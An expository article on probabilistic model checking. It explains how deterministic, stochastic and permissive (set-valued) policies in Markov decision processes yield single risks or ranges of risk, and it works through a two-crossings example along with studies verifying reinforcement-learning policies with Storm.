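# Deterministic, stochastic and permissive policies in probabilistic verification: what allowing several actions per state does to a safety guarantee

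## Markov decision processes, policies and the probability of reaching a bad state

Probabilistic verification is the part of computer science that checks, by calculation on a mathematical model, whether a system with random behaviour meets a precise requirement. Dräger, Forejt and colleagues (2015), in *Permissive Controller Synthesis for Probabilistic Systems*, give the example of brakes that may fail to deploy with probability at most one in a million. Chance enters such models because sensors are noisy, parts wear out and messages get lost. Most systems of interest also involve choice: a robot can drive round an obstacle or wait for it to move. The standard model for chance and choice together is the Markov decision process, or MDP, and a rule for making the choices is a policy. (The literature also says strategy, scheduler, adversary or controller.)

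A deterministic policy picks one action in each state. A stochastic policy gives each action in a state a fixed probability. A permissive policy specifies only a set of allowed actions in each state, and the system may take any of them. Deterministic and stochastic policies each lead to a single probability of reaching a bad state, but a permissive policy leads to a range, so a safety guarantee must hold for the highest probability in that range.

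### States, actions and policies

An MDP consists of a finite set of states, including one initial state, a finite set of actions, and a function P. Each state has at least one enabled action. For an enabled action a in state s, P(s, a, t) is the probability that taking a in s leads to state t. At each step of a run, the policy picks an enabled action, and the next state is drawn at random from that action's distribution.

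An MDP with only one enabled action in every state is a Markov chain. It has exactly one policy, as *Efficient computation of exact solutions for quantitative model checking* (2012) points out, so every event has a single probability. In an MDP where some states enable several actions, an event has a probability only under a given policy.

A history-dependent policy, the most general kind, takes the whole run so far as its input. A memoryless policy takes only the current state, so it treats a state the same way however the run got there. Fixing either kind of policy turns the MDP into a Markov chain. With a memoryless policy, the chain has the same states as the MDP. For a history-dependent policy, *Modeling and Verification of Probabilistic Systems* (Katoen, 2018) makes each history a separate state, so the chain is infinite even when the MDP is finite.

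The reachability probability of a set of states is the probability that a run ever enters it. In a Markov chain, each finite path that ends at its first arrival in the set has a probability equal to the product of the transition probabilities along it, and the reachability probability is the sum of these path probabilities. When the set consists of the bad states, which the system is supposed to avoid, the reachability probability is the risk.

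### Two crossings

Suppose an agent has to make two crossings in a row. It can take each one fast, which fails with probability 0.1, or slow, which never fails. If a crossing fails, the agent enters a crashed state and stays there. If it completes the second crossing, it reaches the far side. The safety requirement is that the probability of crashing is at most a threshold of 0.1.

The MDP has four states: first crossing, second crossing, far side and crashed. Only the crossings offer a choice, so there are four memoryless deterministic policies.

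| First crossing | Second crossing | Risk | Within the threshold of 0.1? |
|---|---|---|---|
| slow | slow | 0 | yes |
| fast | slow | 0.1 | yes |
| slow | fast | 0.1 | yes |
| fast | fast | 0.19 | no |

Under fast-fast, two paths lead to the crash. Either the first crossing fails, with probability 0.1, or it succeeds and the second one fails, with probability 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. Together they make 0.19. (The answer isn't 0.2, because an agent that has crashed at the first crossing never attempts the second.)

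### The smallest and the largest risk

Before a policy is chosen, an MDP can still be described by its minimum and maximum reachability probabilities over all policies, including history-dependent ones. Which one matters depends on who makes the choices. *Quantitative Verification* (Křetínský, 2021) distinguishes controllable from uncontrollable choices. A designer who will pick the policy needs the minimum, which shows whether some policy keeps the risk low. If someone else or an uncontrolled environment makes the choices, every policy has to be acceptable, so the maximum is the relevant number.

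Both numbers come out of systems of equations, one equation per state, that carry the name of the mathematician Richard Bellman. Write x(s) for the largest risk starting from s. Then:

- x(s) = 1 if s is a bad state
- x(s) = 0 if no policy can reach a bad state from s
- x(s) = the maximum, over the actions a enabled in s, of Σ P(s, a, t) · x(t), in every other state, where the sum runs over all next states t

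The equations for the smallest risk use a minimum instead of the maximum. Their second line also covers more states, because it sets x(s) = 0 for every state s from which at least one policy avoids the bad states with certainty.

The risk at the two crossings is easiest to calculate backwards, starting from the second. There, going fast gives 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0 = 0.1 and going slow gives 0, so the largest risk is 0.1. At the first crossing, going fast gives 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19 and going slow gives 0.1, so the largest risk is 0.19. The smallest risk is 0 at both crossings because going slow is always available. The risk in the whole example therefore ranges from 0 to 0.19, and the threshold lies within this range.

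Loops can give these equations more than one solution. Suppose the agent has a third action at the first crossing, *wait*, which leaves it where it is. The equation for the largest risk there becomes x = max(0.19, 0.1, x), which any number between 0.19 and 1 satisfies. The true value is the least solution, and Křetínský states the theorem this way. Katoen instead says "unique solution", which is correct only for models in which no policy can keep the run forever among states whose values are not already fixed. The problem doesn't arise for the smallest risk, because the second line already assigns zero to any state where the agent can safely wait forever.

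### How the numbers are computed

The second line of each system can be worked out from the graph of possible moves alone. For the largest risk, the procedure starts with the set of bad states and repeatedly adds every state in which *some* action has a chance of leading into the set. For the smallest risk, it adds a state only if *every* action has such a chance. In both cases, the states still outside when the set stops growing have value zero. In the crossings example, the second procedure adds nothing to the crashed state, because slow has no chance of leading there from either crossing.

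Value iteration is one of three standard methods for the remaining states. It starts with 1 for the bad states and 0 for all others, puts these numbers into the right-hand side of the equations, and repeats with the result. After n rounds, the value of a state is the largest probability of reaching a bad state within n steps. In the crossings example, the first round gives 0.1 at both crossings, the second gives 0.19 at the first crossing, and after that nothing changes. A model with loops may need infinitely many rounds to reach the exact values, so the usual procedure stops when the values barely change between rounds.

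That stopping rule is unsound. The values converge, but convergence alone gives no criterion for when they are close enough, as *Decisiveness for countable MDPs and insights for NPLCSs and POMDPs* (2020) notes. In a safety check, this error can make a system look safer than it is, because the values approach the largest risk from below. A computed value of 0.0999 may correspond to a true risk above 0.1. Some variants are sound, such as the method in *Sound Value Iteration* (2018), which also computes an upper bound that a verifier can compare with the threshold.

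Linear programming, the minimisation or maximisation of a linear expression under linear inequalities, gives the exact answer. Each maximum in the Bellman equations turns into one inequality per action. With x₁ and x₂ for the largest risks at the two crossings, the program is to minimise x₁ + x₂ subject to

- x₁ ≥ 0.1 + 0.9x₂ and x₁ ≥ x₂
- x₂ ≥ 0.1 and x₂ ≥ 0

and its solution is again x₂ = 0.1 and x₁ = 0.19. (For the smallest risk the inequalities point the other way and the program maximises.) The third method, policy iteration, starts from any memoryless policy, solves the Markov chain it induces, switches to a better action wherever there is one, and repeats until no switch helps.

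Linear programming is better in theory, because it takes polynomial time while value iteration can need exponentially many rounds. In practice, according to *Convex-Analytic View of Query Selection for Safety Verification of Markov Decision Processes* (2026), value iteration often outperforms general-purpose linear programming solvers on common benchmarks. *Probabilistic Model Checking and Autonomy* (2021) describes value iteration as the most common choice in model checking tools.

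Those tools are probabilistic model checkers. A user describes a model and a property, and the program builds the MDP, solves the equations and reports either a number or a yes or no. PRISM is one of the main ones, and its modelling language has become a de facto standard. An overview from the University of Oxford lists Markov chains, MDPs and timed models among PRISM's inputs. Storm is newer, with an emphasis on speed and on use from Python. In either program, the query `Pmax=? [F "crashed"]` returns the largest risk in the crossings example, where F means "at some point in the future".

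*Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm* (Volk, Heck and colleagues, 2026) analyses First Orchard, a children's board game in which the players must pick all the fruit before a raven reaches the orchard. A die decides most moves, and the players choose which fruit to pick only when it shows a basket. The model has about 22,500 states, and the maximum probability of winning is 0.6314. Loosening Storm's precision setting from its default of 0.000001 to 0.1 lowers the computed probability to 0.5815. If the target were a crash instead of a win, the same error would make the system look safer than it is.

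Storm also returns a policy that attains the maximum. Volk and colleagues apply it to the MDP and get a Markov chain, in which every further question has a single answer. Under the policy that is best for winning, the probability that the players collect all the cherries before the raven arrives is 0.773. Under the policy that is best for collecting cherries, this probability is 0.912.

### Why memoryless deterministic policies are enough

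The policy that Storm returns for the Orchard game fixes one action per state and ignores the past. For plain reachability in a finite MDP, one such memoryless deterministic policy attains the largest reachability probability from every state at once, and another attains the smallest. Křetínský states that this holds even when compared with policies that may use both memory and randomness.

Half of the proof shows that no policy can fall outside the minimum and maximum values from value iteration. For the maximum, any policy's probability of reaching a bad state within n + 1 steps is a weighted average, over the first actions it might choose, of the probability of reaching one in the n steps that remain. This average can't exceed its largest entry, so if no policy exceeds the computed value for n steps, none exceeds it for n + 1. Letting n grow extends the claim to unlimited runs. The same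 reasoning with the smallest entry covers the minimum. Because randomising only averages the values of the actions, it never extends the range of probabilities that policies can achieve.

The other half constructs a policy that attains the value. For the smallest risk, it is enough to pick, in each state, any action that attains the minimum in the Bellman equation. For the largest risk, picking any action that attains the maximum can fail. For example, waiting at the first crossing leaves every option available, so it has the value 0.19, the same as going fast. But an agent that always waits never crashes, so its risk is zero. The policy for the largest risk therefore picks, among the actions that attain the maximum, one that has a chance of bringing the run a step nearer to the bad states, counting steps along the shortest route that uses only maximizing actions. Katoen completes the argument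 by noting that this policy induces a Markov chain whose linear equations have only one solution. The policy's risks and the largest risks both satisfy these equations, so they are equal.

A safety check against all of the infinitely many policies therefore reduces to a check against finitely many. If some history-dependent policy breaks a bound on the risk, Dräger and colleagues note, a memoryless one breaks it as well. But twenty crossings with two actions each already have more than a million memoryless deterministic policies, so the tools solve equations instead of checking the policies one by one.

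The result requires a finite model, because with infinitely many states there may be no policy that attains the largest probability, only policies that come ever closer to it. It also covers plain reachability but not every property built from it. With a deadline, the best action can depend on how many steps remain, so the policy has to keep track of the steps taken. *noDice* (2026) recalls that the probability of reaching one set *given* that the run reaches another can also require memory. Katoen gives a small MDP in which the requirement is to visit two places. A deterministic memoryless policy always sets off towards the same one and succeeds with probability 0, while a policy that alternates succeeds with probability 1.

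### What a safety requirement bounds

The threshold can be zero, which is called absolute safety, or positive. At threshold zero, a fast crossing that fails once in a million attempts violates the requirement just as one that fails once in ten does, so the graph procedure can settle the question without the exact probabilities. In the crossings example, only going slow at both crossings passes. At a positive threshold, the exact probabilities matter, and the risk accumulates along the run. The agent can go fast at the first crossing only if it goes slow at the second, so the state and action alone no longer determine whether a step is safe.

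Requirements can also set either an upper or a lower bound on a probability. "The risk of a crash is at most 0.1" is an upper bound on the probability of reaching a bad state, and it holds for every policy exactly when the largest risk is at most 0.1. As Katoen notes, if the largest risk is at most ε, the system avoids the bad states with probability at least 1 − ε under every policy. "The agent gets to the far side with probability at least 0.9" is a lower bound on the probability of reaching a goal. For every policy to meet it, the *smallest* probability of reaching the goal must be at least 0.9.

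In the original example the two requirements are equivalent, because every run ends either in a crash or on the far side. The largest probability of crashing is 0.19, so the smallest probability of arriving is 0.81. If the agent can also wait, the requirements are no longer equivalent. An agent that waits forever satisfies any upper bound on the probability of crashing but never reaches the far side.

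## Stochastic policies: one distribution, one probability

Each of the four policies for the two crossings always takes the same action at the same crossing. An agent can also choose at random, for instance going fast with probability 0.4 and slow with probability 0.6. Its runs then have two sources of randomness, the agent's choice and the environment's response. A verifier can combine them, so the policy still has a single risk.

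### The induced Markov chain

A memoryless stochastic policy π assigns to each state a probability distribution over the actions enabled there. We write π(a | s) for the probability of taking action a in state s. A deterministic policy is the special case in which one action in each state has probability 1.

To get from s to t, the agent has to pick some action and that action has to lead to t. For a particular action a, both things happen with probability π(a | s) · P(s, a, t). Adding up over the actions gives the transition probabilities of the induced Markov chain:

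Pπ(s, t) = Σ π(a | s) · P(s, a, t), where the sum runs over all actions a enabled in s.

With no choices left, the Bellman equations lose their maximum and become ordinary linear equations.

Suppose the agent independently chooses to go fast with probability p at each crossing. From the first crossing, the chain moves to the crashed state with probability p × 0.1 + (1 − p) × 0 = 0.1p, and to the second crossing with probability 1 − 0.1p. The probabilities of crashing and getting across are the same at the second crossing. The agent therefore gets across both with probability (1 − 0.1p)², so the risk of a crash is 1 − (1 − 0.1p)².

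| Probability p of going fast | Risk | Within the threshold of 0.1? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | yes |
| 0.4 | 0.0784 | yes |
| 0.5 | 0.0975 | yes |
| 0.6 | 0.1164 | no |
| 1 | 0.19 | no |

The risk passes the threshold at a p of about 0.513.

The numbers are the same if the agent makes both draws before it sets out. At p = 0.5 it then picks each of the four deterministic policies with probability one quarter, and the average of their risks, 0, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.19, is 0.0975.

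But the risk does depend on how the agent makes its draws. If it tosses one fair coin at the start and then goes fast at both crossings or slow at both, its risk is the average of 0.19 and 0, which is 0.095. "Fast half the time" is therefore not enough to specify a policy. Main and Randour (2025), in *Mixing Any Cocktail with Limited Ingredients*, distinguish behavioural policies, which draw at every step, from mixed policies, which draw a whole deterministic policy once and stick to it. By Kuhn's theorem, each kind can reproduce the behaviour of the other. But to reproduce a coin toss at every step of an endless run, a mixed policy has to draw from uncountably many deterministic policies, infinitely many of which need infinite memory.

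### Why learning algorithms produce stochastic policies

Randomness never lowers the minimum risk, but many agents use it, mainly because of how they learn. In reinforcement learning, an agent acts in an environment, collects rewards and adjusts its policy to collect more. An agent that always takes the same action in a state never finds out what the other actions would have earned.

Policy gradient methods, a large family of learning algorithms that includes the popular PPO (proximal policy optimisation), build this exploration into the policy. The policy is typically a neural network that takes a state and returns a probability for each action. During training, the agent samples its actions from these probabilities, and actions become more likely when followed by high rewards and less likely when followed by low ones. The adjustments are small because the probabilities vary smoothly with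 the network's parameters. If the network instead returned a single action from a finite set, its choice could not be adjusted gradually, because it would stay the same and then suddenly jump.

Some methods learn a deterministic policy directly when the actions are continuous, such as setting the angle of a steering wheel. Montenegro, Cesani and colleagues (2025) discuss one such method in *Learning Deterministic Policies with Policy Gradients in Constrained Markov Decision Processes*. It relies entirely on the environment's randomness for exploration, and they warn that it may struggle where the environment has too little randomness.

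### When a policy has to randomise

A stochastic policy can also be the best one when a reward competes with a bound on the risk. In an example with only one of the two crossings, going fast earns a reward of 1, going slow earns nothing, and the risk must not exceed 0.05.

Always going slow is safe and earns 0. Always going fast earns 1 but has a risk of 0.1, twice the limit. These are the only deterministic policies, and memory doesn't help because there is only one decision. An agent that goes fast with probability p has an expected reward of p and a risk of 0.1p. The limit allows any p up to 0.5, so the best policy goes fast with probability 0.5. It earns 0.5 on average, while the best deterministic policy within the limit earns 0.

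With two crossings, a reward of 1 for each fast attempt and a threshold of 0.1, the agent does not need to randomise. Each fast attempt adds 0.1 to the risk, so the threshold allows exactly one, and the agent can go fast at the first crossing and slow at the second. A threshold of 0.15 would lie between the risks of the deterministic policies, and the agent would have to randomise again.

Etessami, Kwiatkowska and colleagues (2008), in *Multi-Objective Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes*, give an example with two goals and no reward. The initial state has three actions. The first leads to goal 1 with probability 0.6 and never to goal 2, the second leads to goal 2 with probability 0.8 and never to goal 1, and the third leads to each goal with probability 0.5. No single action meets a requirement of at least 0.55 for goal 1 and at least 0.25 for goal 2, but tossing a fair coin between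 the first and the third gives exactly those probabilities. They prove that, for any number of reachability goals, if some policy achieves a given combination of probabilities, so does some memoryless stochastic policy. Linear programming finds such a policy in time polynomial in the size of the MDP.

Randomness can also replace memory. In Katoen's example of two places to visit, an agent without memory visits both with probability 1 if it tosses a coin each time it returns to the middle.

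Main and Randour give the example of a commuter who chooses between a bicycle and a train that a strike may delay. The commuter wants to arrive within 40 time units with a probability above 90% and to take fewer than 27 on average. No deterministic policy meets both goals, even with memory, but a mixture of "always wait for the train" and "try the train twice, then cycle" does. In general, if each of d quantities has a finite expectation under every policy, a mixture of at most d + 1 deterministic policies can achieve any combination of expected values that some policy achieves. Main and Randour conclude that in many cases randomness is useful only for balancing several quantities against each other.

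One can reasonably object to calling the half-and-half policy safe, because its risk of 0.05 is the risk before the coin toss. Once the coin has come up "fast", the agent faces a risk of 0.1, and someone watching that run has little reason to care about the runs in which the coin came up "slow". The bound describes many runs taken together, so it suits a fleet of delivery robots better than one patient's treatment. Montenegro and colleagues add that practical applications often require a deterministic policy for reliability, safety and traceability. A fault is easier to trace when the same state always leads to the same action.

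### Checking only the most likely action

Verifying a stochastic policy using only its most likely action in each state gives a result for a different, deterministic policy that always takes that action. This is faster because fewer states are reachable, but the result may not hold for the stochastic policy.

At p = 0.4, the most likely action at both crossings is slow, so the shortcut gives a risk of 0, but the true risk is 0.0784. At p = 0.6, the most likely action is fast, and the shortcut gives 0.19 when the true risk is 0.1164. The shortcut can therefore underestimate or overestimate the risk, and the size of the error depends little on how close the policy is to deterministic. Moving p from 0.49 to 0.51 changes the true risk by less than 0.004 but raises the shortcut's result from 0 to 0.19. At p = 0.51, the true risk is 0.0994, so the policy meets the threshold, but the shortcut rejects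 it.

The more dangerous mistake is to accept an unsafe policy, and longer runs make it worse. With ten crossings instead of two and p = 0.4, the true risk is 1 − 0.96¹⁰, or about 0.34, while the shortcut still gives 0. If the crossings never end, the true risk is 1, as it is for any fixed positive chance of an accident per step, however small.

### Gross and Spieker's experiment

Gross and Spieker (2024), in *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies*, compared the shortcut with verifying the full distribution on neural networks they had trained with PPO. Their method takes an MDP model of the environment, a trained policy and a property to check, and has three steps.

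1. Starting from the initial state, the program asks the policy for its action probabilities, keeps every action whose probability is above zero, adds the states these actions can lead to, and repeats this for each new state. The result is a smaller MDP. At this stage it records which actions are possible but not how likely they are, so it would give only a range of risks.
2. The program multiplies each transition probability by the probability of the action and adds up the products, as in the formula for the induced chain. In Gross and Spieker's illustration, an agent at position A chooses UP with probability 0.3, and UP leads to position B with probability 0.2. UP therefore contributes 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06 to the probability of moving from A to B.
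3. Storm computes the probability of the property in the resulting Markov chain.

The program uses only the network's output, so the number of layers and neurons doesn't limit the method. Gross and Spieker contrast this with earlier techniques that analyze the inside of the network and scale poorly as it grows. The number of states still limits the method, which also requires discrete states and actions and a memoryless policy.

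They tested three environments, two of which are simplified versions of Atari games:

- In Freeway, a chicken tries to cross a busy road by moving up, moving down or standing still. The game ends when it reaches the other side or a car hits it.
- In Crazy Climber, the player climbs a wall and moves left, moves right or stays put to avoid falling objects. Each level climbed earns a reward of 1.
- In Avoidance, an agent shares a grid with two moving obstacles and earns 100 for every step without a collision.

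Gross and Spieker trained one policy per environment. The networks had two layers, with 64 neurons for Freeway and Avoidance and 1,024 for Crazy Climber. For each form of verification, the table gives the resulting probability, the number of states and the total time. The last column gives the largest probability that any policy could reach, regardless of the trained policy.

| Question | Most likely actions only | Stochastic policy | Whole MDP |
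|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway: does the chicken reach the other side? | 0.7 (123 states, 2.5 s) | 0.7 (496 states, 11 s) | 1.0 (496 states, 0.06 s) |
| Freeway: does it go back to the start after entering the road? | 1.0 (21 states, 0.5 s) | 1.0 (272 states, 6 s) | 1.0 (272 states, 0.07 s) |
| Crazy Climber: is there ever a collision? | 0.0 (8,192 states, 146 s) | 1.0 (40,960 states, 1,313 s) | 1.0 (40,960 states, 0.4 s) |
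| Avoidance: is there a collision in under 100 steps? | 0.84 (625 states, 1.5 s) | 0.84 (15,625 states, 1,325 s) | 1.0 (15,625 states, 2.0 s) |

For Crazy Climber, an engineer who verified only the most likely actions would conclude that the agent never collides, but the agent that samples its actions collides with probability 1. As with the endless crossings, the likely explanation is that the question has no time limit, so a small probability of a bad move can add up to 1 if the climb goes on long enough.

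In Freeway and Avoidance the answers agree to the precision shown in the table. Three matches out of four don't show how often the shortcut works, because there was only one trained policy per environment. The shortcut's output also doesn't show which row is wrong, so finding out requires running the full verification.

Checking the stochastic policy takes much longer than checking only the most likely actions. It reaches between 4 and 25 times as many states, and for Avoidance the time rises from 1.5 seconds to 22 minutes. It is also far slower than analysing the whole MDP, presumably because the program has to query the neural network in every state. Gross and Spieker argue that their method runs out of memory later than an analysis of the whole MDP does. In these tests, though, the saving was modest. The stochastic policy reached every state that the whole-MDP analysis built, and the chain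 had somewhat over half to almost three quarters as many transitions. A network that gives every action at least a tiny probability can reach every state that the MDP can. The slower check does, however, give a result for the trained agent. The whole-MDP analysis of Freeway shows only that some policy gets the chicken across with certainty, whereas the trained one manages it 70% of the time.

### Later applications

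The clearest later use of the method is in quantum reinforcement learning, where a quantum circuit replaces the neural network and a measurement of the circuit selects the action, which makes the policy inherently stochastic. In *Formal Verification of Noisy Quantum Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Gross (2025) simulates the circuit on an ordinary computer, calculates the exact probability of each action and builds the induced chain with the same weighted sum.

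Gross trained a quantum and a classical policy for each of three environments. In Freeway, the quantum policy gets the chicken across with probability 0.621, and the classical policy with probability 0.7. In Ski, a small navigation task, they reach the goal with probabilities 0.437 and 0.45. In Frozen Lake, where an agent must cross slippery ice without falling into a hole, both policies almost always fail, with success probabilities of 0.03 and 0.04. The quantum policy is about twice as likely (0.124 against 0.061) to move along the top edge and fall into one particular hole. Gross compared single training runs and didn't aim for strong agents, so the results are weak evidence about quantum learning in general. They do show that the method can rank two stochastic policies by an exact probability instead of an estimate from sample runs.

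Gross then added simulated hardware noise, which changes the action probabilities and therefore the chain. Bit-flip noise, which inverts the basic unit of quantum information, lowered the probability of reaching the goal in every environment. But a small amount of amplitude damping, another kind of noise, raised the quantum policy's success in Ski to 27% above the classical policy's. Noise that moves the agent's choices away from what it learned in training can therefore make them better or worse, just as the shortcut's error can be in either direction.

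Other work from the same line of research uses deterministic policies. In *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models*, Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb (2025) let language models choose the actions in small tasks such as Frozen Lake. A language model normally draws each piece of text at random, so it is a stochastic policy, but Ollama, the program they used to run the models, gave no access to the probabilities. They therefore fixed the random seed, so that the same prompt always produced the same answer, and verified the resulting deterministic policy. Their results hold for a model with that seed and may not hold with another seed. They note that access to the probabilities might allow the stochastic method.

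Three case studies from 2026 also verify one action per state, using COOL-MC, a tool that connects reinforcement learning with Storm. *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC* (Gross, 2026) studies sepsis treatment in intensive care, on a model built from about 17,000 patient records. The second, *COOL-MC* (2026), covers a blood bank's platelet stock. The third, *COOL-MC* (Gross, 2026), covers the maintenance of three bridges over 20 years under a shared budget.

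In the bridge study, Storm checked a deterministic version of the trained policy. The full MDP has 156,579 states and about 51 million transitions. In the check for a bridge failure, the policy reached 27,856 states and about 227,000 transitions, and the check took 51 seconds. The probability that some bridge fails is 0.0355 under this policy and zero under the best possible one. The deterioration rates are artificial, so the figure is not an estimate for real bridges. The bridge and platelet policies were both trained with PPO, which samples actions during training. The 0.0355 is correct for an agent that always takes the one action the verifier looked up, but the failure probability could be higher or lower if the agent keeps sampling after training.

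### What the number assumes

The risk computed for a stochastic policy is exact only if the agent draws a fresh action at every step from the same distribution used to build the induced chain. The model of the environment must also be correct, as it must for every kind of policy. The assumption about the distribution is easier to break without noticing, because several routine changes alter the distribution while the agent appears to behave much as before.

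Retraining can change a policy's probabilities, and so can adjusting the temperature, a setting that many systems apply when they turn a network's scores into probabilities. A lower temperature shifts probability towards the likelier actions. With two actions, halving it squares the odds between them. An agent that goes fast with probability 0.51 has a risk of 0.0994 and passes the check. Halving the temperature leaves the network unchanged but raises the probability of going fast to 0.52 and the risk to 0.1013, so the agent fails.

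The largest change is to stop sampling and always take the most likely action, which gives the same agent a risk of 0.19. Montenegro and colleagues propose doing this deliberately, by training a stochastic policy and then switching off the randomness before deployment. In their setting the stochastic policy is a deterministic one with added noise, and they prove that, under certain conditions, training leads to the best deterministic policy that satisfies the constraints. The proof covers the long-run result of training and doesn't show that a risk calculated for the noisy policy also holds for the version without noise.

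Sometimes the true distribution isn't available. Gross's quantum chain is exact when the simulated noise matches the noise in training, but it is an idealised approximation for a policy trained on physical hardware, where the noise is unknown. If engineers know the action probabilities only within bounds, they get a range of risks instead of one number. If they know the new distribution exactly, they can build and check a new chain, which took about 22 minutes for the Crazy Climber policy.

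## Permissive policies: a set of actions and a range of probabilities

Calculating the exact risk of a stochastic policy requires knowing how often the agent takes each action, and these probabilities are often unknown. A doctor given a list of acceptable treatments chooses by her own judgement, and an agent that is still learning keeps changing its probabilities. A designer can still fix which actions are allowed. A permissive policy does this by assigning each state a list of allowed actions.

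### The definition and its names

A permissive policy τ assigns to each state s a non-empty set τ(s) of actions enabled in s. Whenever the system is in s, it may take any action in τ(s) and no other. The set can't be empty, because a system with no allowed action would be stuck. A deterministic policy is the special case in which every set contains exactly one action. The least restrictive permissive policy allows every enabled action in every state.

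Dräger and colleagues call a permissive policy a multi-strategy. *Non-Deterministic Policies in Markovian Decision Processes* (Milani Fard and Pineau, 2014) uses "non-deterministic policy". *Clinician-in-the-Loop Decision Making* (Tang, Modi and colleagues, 2020) uses "set-valued policy" instead, because the map from states to sets is itself deterministic. The term "non-deterministic policy" is also easy to confuse with "stochastic policy", although in computer science nondeterminism usually means an open choice with no probabilities attached.

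Milani Fard and Pineau, who had medical software in mind, argue that ordinary policies are too prescriptive for doctors to accept because they name one treatment and leave little room for judgement. When several treatments have nearly the same expected outcome, the software can list them all, and the doctor can choose by side effects, cost or facts about the patient that the model leaves out. In a web navigation experiment, people given hints from such a policy did better than either people or the computer alone. Dräger and colleagues instead allow several actions so that a controller can carry on when one of them unexpectedly becomes unavailable.

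### Compliant policies and the smaller MDP

An ordinary policy complies with τ exactly when, in every state s, it takes only actions in τ(s). For a memoryless stochastic policy π, this means that π(a | s) = 0 for every action a outside τ(s). A compliant policy can be deterministic or stochastic, can base its choices on the whole run so far, and can leave some allowed actions unused.

Suppose a permissive policy for the two crossings allows both fast and slow at the first crossing but only slow at the second. Two deterministic policies comply with it, slow-slow and fast-slow. A stochastic policy also complies if it goes fast with some probability p at the first crossing and always goes slow at the second. The risk of such a policy is 0.1p, which can be anything from 0 to 0.1.

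To analyse a permissive policy τ, a verifier deletes every disallowed action from the MDP. Each state keeps at least one action, so the result is still an MDP, and its policies are exactly those that comply with τ. The lowest and highest reachability probabilities under τ are therefore the minimum and maximum in the smaller MDP. Standard MDP methods compute both, using Bellman equations that include only the actions in τ(s).

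The theorem about memoryless deterministic policies also applies to the smaller MDP, so one such policy attains the lowest probability in the range and another attains the highest. Every value in between is also possible, because an agent can toss a biased coin at the start and then follow either the best or the worst compliant policy for the whole run. Its risk is the average of the two policies' risks, weighted by the coin's probabilities.

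Milani Fard and Pineau work with expected rewards instead of probabilities. They define the value of a permissive policy as the expected reward when the user always picks the worst allowed action, and they compute it with a change of sign. They negate all the rewards, find the best policy in the smaller MDP, and negate its value. In the crossings example, let reaching the far side earn 1 and let both actions be allowed everywhere. The best policy for the negated reward goes fast twice and gets −0.81, so the guaranteed value is 0.81. Any algorithm that finds optimal policies can do this, so evaluating a permissive policy is no harder than solving an ordinary MDP. (Choosing a good permissive policy is a harder problem.)

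The same step works when the environment makes choices of its own. Dräger and colleagues describe a robot that moves between four locations while a second robot may get in its way. The first robot should arrive within 5 moves on average, whatever the second robot does. Their permissive policy lets it start by going south or east and fixes its moves after that. In the worst case, starting south takes 3.5 moves on average and starting east takes 5, so the requirement holds either way.

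Finding a single good policy for the robot means solving a game between two players with opposite aims. Checking a permissive policy is simpler because, in the worst case, whoever picks among the allowed actions and the second robot both choose as badly as possible. Once the disallowed actions are deleted, one player can therefore make both kinds of choice, and the game becomes an MDP.

### Every compliant policy, or only some

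A verifier who has computed the range can use it to settle two different claims about a permissive policy.

| Requirement | Every compliant policy meets it if | Some compliant policy meets it if |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of a bad state at most a threshold | the maximum is at most the threshold | the minimum is at most the threshold |
| Probability of a goal at least a bound | the minimum is at least the bound | the maximum is at least the bound |

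A permissive policy is safe only if *every* compliant policy meets the requirement. Dräger and colleagues call such a permissive policy "sound". The weaker claim that *at least one* compliant policy meets the requirement is enough only if the planner then picks that policy.

For the two crossings and the threshold of 0.1, the results for five permissive policies are:

| Allowed at the first crossing | Allowed at the second crossing | Risk | Every compliant policy within 0.1? | Some compliant policy within 0.1? |
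|---|---|---|---|---|
| fast, slow | slow | 0 to 0.1 | yes | yes |
| slow | fast, slow | 0 to 0.1 | yes | yes |
| fast, slow | fast, slow | 0 to 0.19 | no | yes |
| fast | fast, slow | 0.1 to 0.19 | no | yes |
| fast | fast | 0.19 | no | no |

Judging actions one at a time makes it easy to confuse the two claims. Tang and colleagues describe a naive construction that allows every action whose value is close enough to the best possible value. An action's value is usually defined on the assumption that the agent acts optimally afterwards. Under a permissive policy, the agent may instead take any allowed action, so the assumption can fail.

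The same thing happens at the crossings. Going fast at the first crossing has a risk of 0.1 if the agent then goes slow. Going fast at the second crossing also has a risk of 0.1, measured from that crossing. Each action stays within the threshold when judged on its own, so the construction allows both actions at both crossings. The worst case is then going fast at both, which has a risk of 0.19.

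### Allowing more actions can only widen the range

Suppose a second permissive policy allows everything that τ allows and perhaps more. Every policy that complies with τ also complies with the second one, so the minimum probability over the second's compliant policies can't be higher than τ's, and the maximum can't be lower. The second policy's range therefore contains τ's.

Milani Fard and Pineau prove this for the worst case, noting that the old worst choice is still available after the addition. In the two-robot example, also letting the first robot go north at one location raises the worst-case number of moves above 5, though not above 16. An addition doesn't always widen the range. If a third action at each crossing were as safe as going slow, allowing it would leave the range unchanged.

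It follows that removing actions from a safe permissive policy leaves it safe, as long as each state keeps at least one action. A doctor can cross out treatments that a patient refuses, or a robot can lose the use of one motor, without a new safety check, provided the remaining actions still work as they do in the model. By contrast, a claim that *some* compliant policy is safe stays true when actions are added but may become false when they are removed. For example, some compliant policy is safe when both actions are allowed at both crossings, but none is once slow is removed at both.

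### The range around a stochastic policy

Every memoryless stochastic policy complies with the permissive policy that allows exactly the actions the stochastic policy gives positive probability, so its risk lies within the permissive policy's range. If the top of that range is within the threshold, a verifier can approve the stochastic policy without using the exact values of its probabilities. The approval remains valid after retraining or a change of temperature, provided no further action gets a positive probability.

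The converse doesn't hold, because a stochastic policy can be safe when the permissive policy made from its actions is not. The agent that goes fast with probability 0.5 at each crossing has a risk of 0.0975, which is within the threshold. But it gives positive probability to both actions at both crossings, and the permissive policy that allows those actions has a risk ranging from 0 to 0.19, which goes above the threshold.

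Both results are correct, because someone who is merely free to choose between the two actions can go fast both times.

The range also stays the same however small an action's probability is, as long as it is positive. An agent that goes fast one time in a million at each crossing has a risk of about 0.0000002, but its set of actions has the same range of 0 to 0.19.

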